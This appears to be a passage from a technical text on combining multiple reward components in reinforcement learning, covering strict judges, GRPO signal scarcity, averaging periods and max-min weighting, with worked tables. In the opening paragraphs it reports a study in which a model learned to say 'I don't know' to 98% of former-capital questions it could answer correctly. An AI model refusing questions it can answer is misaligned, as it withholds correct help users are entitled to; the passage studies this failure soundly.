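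A shared error can do more damage than the number of wrong verdicts suggests. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. One strict judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions produced twelve correct answers of this kind, and the judge rejected eleven. Afterwards, on new questions, a Llama model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

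Random rejections did less harm than the four strict judges. At the same overall abstention rate, the model refused 50% of the former capitals with random rejections and 89–98% with the strict judges. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers. Two models trained on the vote refused 85% and 95% of these capitals. Requiring every judge to accept an answer would reject even more correct answers, unless the designer made each judge more lenient.

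Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, so a designer has to check refusals by type of question. Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge, instead rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. This cut refusals to about 10% and gave almost the same true reward as training with an answer key.

### When almost every attempt scores zero

A conjunctive rule can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, even if the judge is perfect. Under GRPO, a group of answers that all score zero has no effect on the reward-driven part of training. The table shows how often a group of eight answers contains at least one that meets all ten criteria, assuming the model meets each criterion independently.

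| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 97% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

This scarcity hindered the minimum in the experiments on correct and brief answers, and may also explain why the single-group version of ProRubric had lower coverage.

The simplest fix is partial credit, such as a small bonus for the fraction of criteria met. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so in any group without a complete success a small bonus has the same effect as a large one, and the model trains on the plain sum until it starts to succeed. Training on the sum helps if the easy criteria are steps towards the hard ones, but if the model can meet the easy criteria while giving up on the hard ones, partial credit brings back the behaviour that the conjunction was meant to prevent.

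A soft minimum also restores some signal. With ten pass-or-fail criteria and t = 5, meeting the first criterion raises the score by 0.02 and meeting the last raises it by 0.55. But GRPO magnifies the small differences in the same way. With one easy and one hard component, a soft minimum gives a higher reward for one success than for none, so it meets the conditions of the theorem in which the model ends up making a brief guess every time.

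Designers normally add bonuses for progress straight to the reward, but *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under a non-linear rule these bonuses may need to be a separate component. For instance, if an agent has 6 units of A and 2 of B, adding a bonus of 1 to A leaves the minimum at 2, so the agent gets no credit for its progress.

Staged training avoids rewarding the easy component on its own by training on the hard component first and adding the joint requirement later. Suppose a model's answers are correct 5% of the time and, independently, brief 10% of the time. Only 4% of groups of eight answers then contain one that is both. If training on correctness alone raises accuracy to 60% and brevity stays at 10%, the share rises to 39%. However, the first stage may also make answers longer because it doesn't reward brevity, and joint success could then stay rare. Like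 gating, staging requires someone to decide which component comes first, but gating has the advantage of rewarding brevity from the start whenever the answer is correct.

### Averaging before or after combining

The earlier coin toss between 10 units of A and 10 of B averages 5 of each, so the minimum of the averages is 5. But every run yields 0 of either A or B, so the average of the minimums is 0. Averaging before or after combining the components gives the same result for a weighted sum, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, but under a non-linear rule the order can change which policy is best.

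The designer also has to choose the period over which to combine the components. Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the agent can produce 10 units of A, 10 of B, or 4 of each. The table shows the results of maximising the minimum.

| What the minimum applies to | Best behaviour | Result per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | 4 of each at every step | 8 of A and 8 of B |
| Each episode's total | A in one step, B in the other | 10 of A and 10 of B |
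| The average over many episodes | Any mixture that balances in the long run | 10 of each on average, possibly 20 and 0 in any one episode |

The right averaging period depends on who is affected by the result. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a system that chooses drug treatments. It could give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither, and the averages would look excellent. But a company that processes thousands of videos a day may care only about average speed and power consumption. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety applies to each answer, so a model can't make up for a dangerous answer with a useless one. Moskovitz and colleagues' constraints apply to average scores, so a mixture of dangerous and useless answers could satisfy them.

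Sometimes several time periods matter at once. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulated three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's dose depends on the task and the worker's skill, and harm rises steeply at about 25 units a day or 400 a month. If the most skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, the daily dose of about 17.5 units is safe, but it adds up to an unsafe 525 units a month.

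The agent trained on daily harm mostly kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The agent trained on monthly totals rotated them and kept everyone near 400, though some daily doses were too high. The agent trained on long-run averages protected the two skilled workers but not the third. Multiplying the scores for all three periods, as a kind of AND, made the third worker's treatment even worse.

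A conjunction protects only the quantities it combines. The product required all three periods to go well, but each period's score was the sum of the three workers' scores, so good scores for some workers could offset a bad score for another. Each worker's score was also S-shaped, so once a worker was far above the limit, going further above it barely lowered the score. Mertens and colleagues present the simulation, which had three runs per method, as a proof of concept and conclude that the task was too hard for everyone to stay safe.

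Combining over a whole episode also requires memory, as thresholds on totals do. In the two-step example, an agent that has produced A should produce B next, and one that has produced B should produce A, even if its surroundings look the same in both cases. The Bellman equation fails here because 10 units of A followed by 10 of B give totals whose minimum is 10, while the minimums of the separate steps add up to 0. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore has the agent take its past rewards into account. If each of two components can have any whole-number total from 0 to 20, keeping track of both totals multiplies the number of situations the agent must distinguish by up to 441.

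### How max-min reinforcement learning finds its weights

In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) average each reward component first and then maximise the lowest average. The agent needs no memory under this rule, as long as it may choose actions at random. They use the link between max-min and worst-case planning over unknown weights to look for the policy whose lowest weighted sum, across all possible weights, is highest.

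The achievable averages form a solid without dents, so the two steps can change places. One can find the best policy for each set of weights, then pick the weights for which this best result is lowest. The algorithm alternates between the two steps:

1. It trains the agent on a weighted sum with the current weights, using an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
2. It tries small random changes to the weights, estimates how each would affect the best attainable value, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

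The second step takes weight away from components that are doing well and gives it to those that lag behind.

Finding the right weights isn't enough to balance the components. Park and colleagues show this with an example from earlier work, in which an agent can choose outcomes of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). The highest weighted sum the agent can get is smallest, at 1.5, when both weights are ½. At these weights the two extremes tie, and an agent that settles on either gets 0 of one component. Park and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness, so that the agent picks each extreme about half the time and averages about 1.5 of each component. The totals roughly balance if it makes this choice many times in a run. But if it chooses only once, it will usually get 3 of one component and 0 of the other, and (1, 1) would be better for someone who needs both every time.

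They compared the method with training on the plain average and with an earlier method that maximises the average of each episode's minimum. In a maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, the agents collected the following on average:

| Method | First type (of 1) | Second type (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min of averages | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Average of minimums | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.76 | 2.56 |

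An agent can collect all four items, so the best policy is the same under all three rules. The differences in results reflect how well each method learned. The average of minimums did worst because the agent earned nothing until it had found both types of item, which seldom happened early in training. The max-min method trains on a weighted sum at every stage, so the agent earns some reward for each item.

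The goals did conflict in a traffic simulation where the agent controlled the lights at a crossing with heavier traffic from the north and south. The reward for each direction was minus its total waiting time. The worst direction scored −1,455 with the max-min method, −1,837 with the average of minimums and −2,397 with the plain average. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. These weights show how much emphasis each direction needed to keep up with the others, not how much its drivers matter. They also depend on the units. If northern delays were recorded in minutes and the others in seconds, the north would appear to have almost no delays, and the method would leave its drivers waiting.
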